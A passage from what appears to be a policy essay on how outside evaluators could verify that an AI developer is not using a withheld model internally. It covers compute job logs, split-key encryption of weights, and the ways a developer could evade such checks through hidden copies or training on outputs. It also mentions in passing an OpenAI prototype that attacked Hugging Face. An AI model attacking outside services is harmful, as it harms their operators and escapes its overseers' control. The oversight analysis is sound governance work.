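| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of new models to improve later ones | Nothing about use, unless evaluators check |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and EU rules | Reports at release, and risk management for internal use | That the model is unreleased, with unverified summaries for regulators |
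| Release before research use | Research with the model until release | When release took place |
| Common perplexity limits | Further training of base models | The scores that developers choose to publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing on their own | Whether anyone is using the model, if their access is wide enough |

Only evaluators embedded in the company could provide good evidence that a capability is unused. Running a strong agent takes many accelerators, and the company's systems ordinarily log the jobs that run on them. An evaluator who could read those logs and match each job to the weights it loaded could see whether anyone had run the withheld model and for what purpose. The evaluator could also trace the output of test runs to check whether it was used for anything besides testing.

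Copies are harder to rule out. The developer could encrypt the stored weights and give part of the key to an outside body, so that nobody could open that file without the body's help. OpenAI already encrypted the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, and sharing the key would be a modest further step. But the developer might have kept another copy, or trained a second model on the first one's outputs. To rule out both with any confidence, evaluators would have to be present from the start of training and follow every version of the weights. A foreign government would also have to trust the evaluators, which would be hard if they come from the developer's own country.

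Even then, the evidence would cover only the past. If evaluators confirm in March that nobody has used the model, the company can still start using it in April. A shared key would prevent that for as long as the outside body refused to cooperate, provided the company couldn't take back control. So far, developers have made this decision themselves, and no outside body is known to have barred a company altogether from using its own model.
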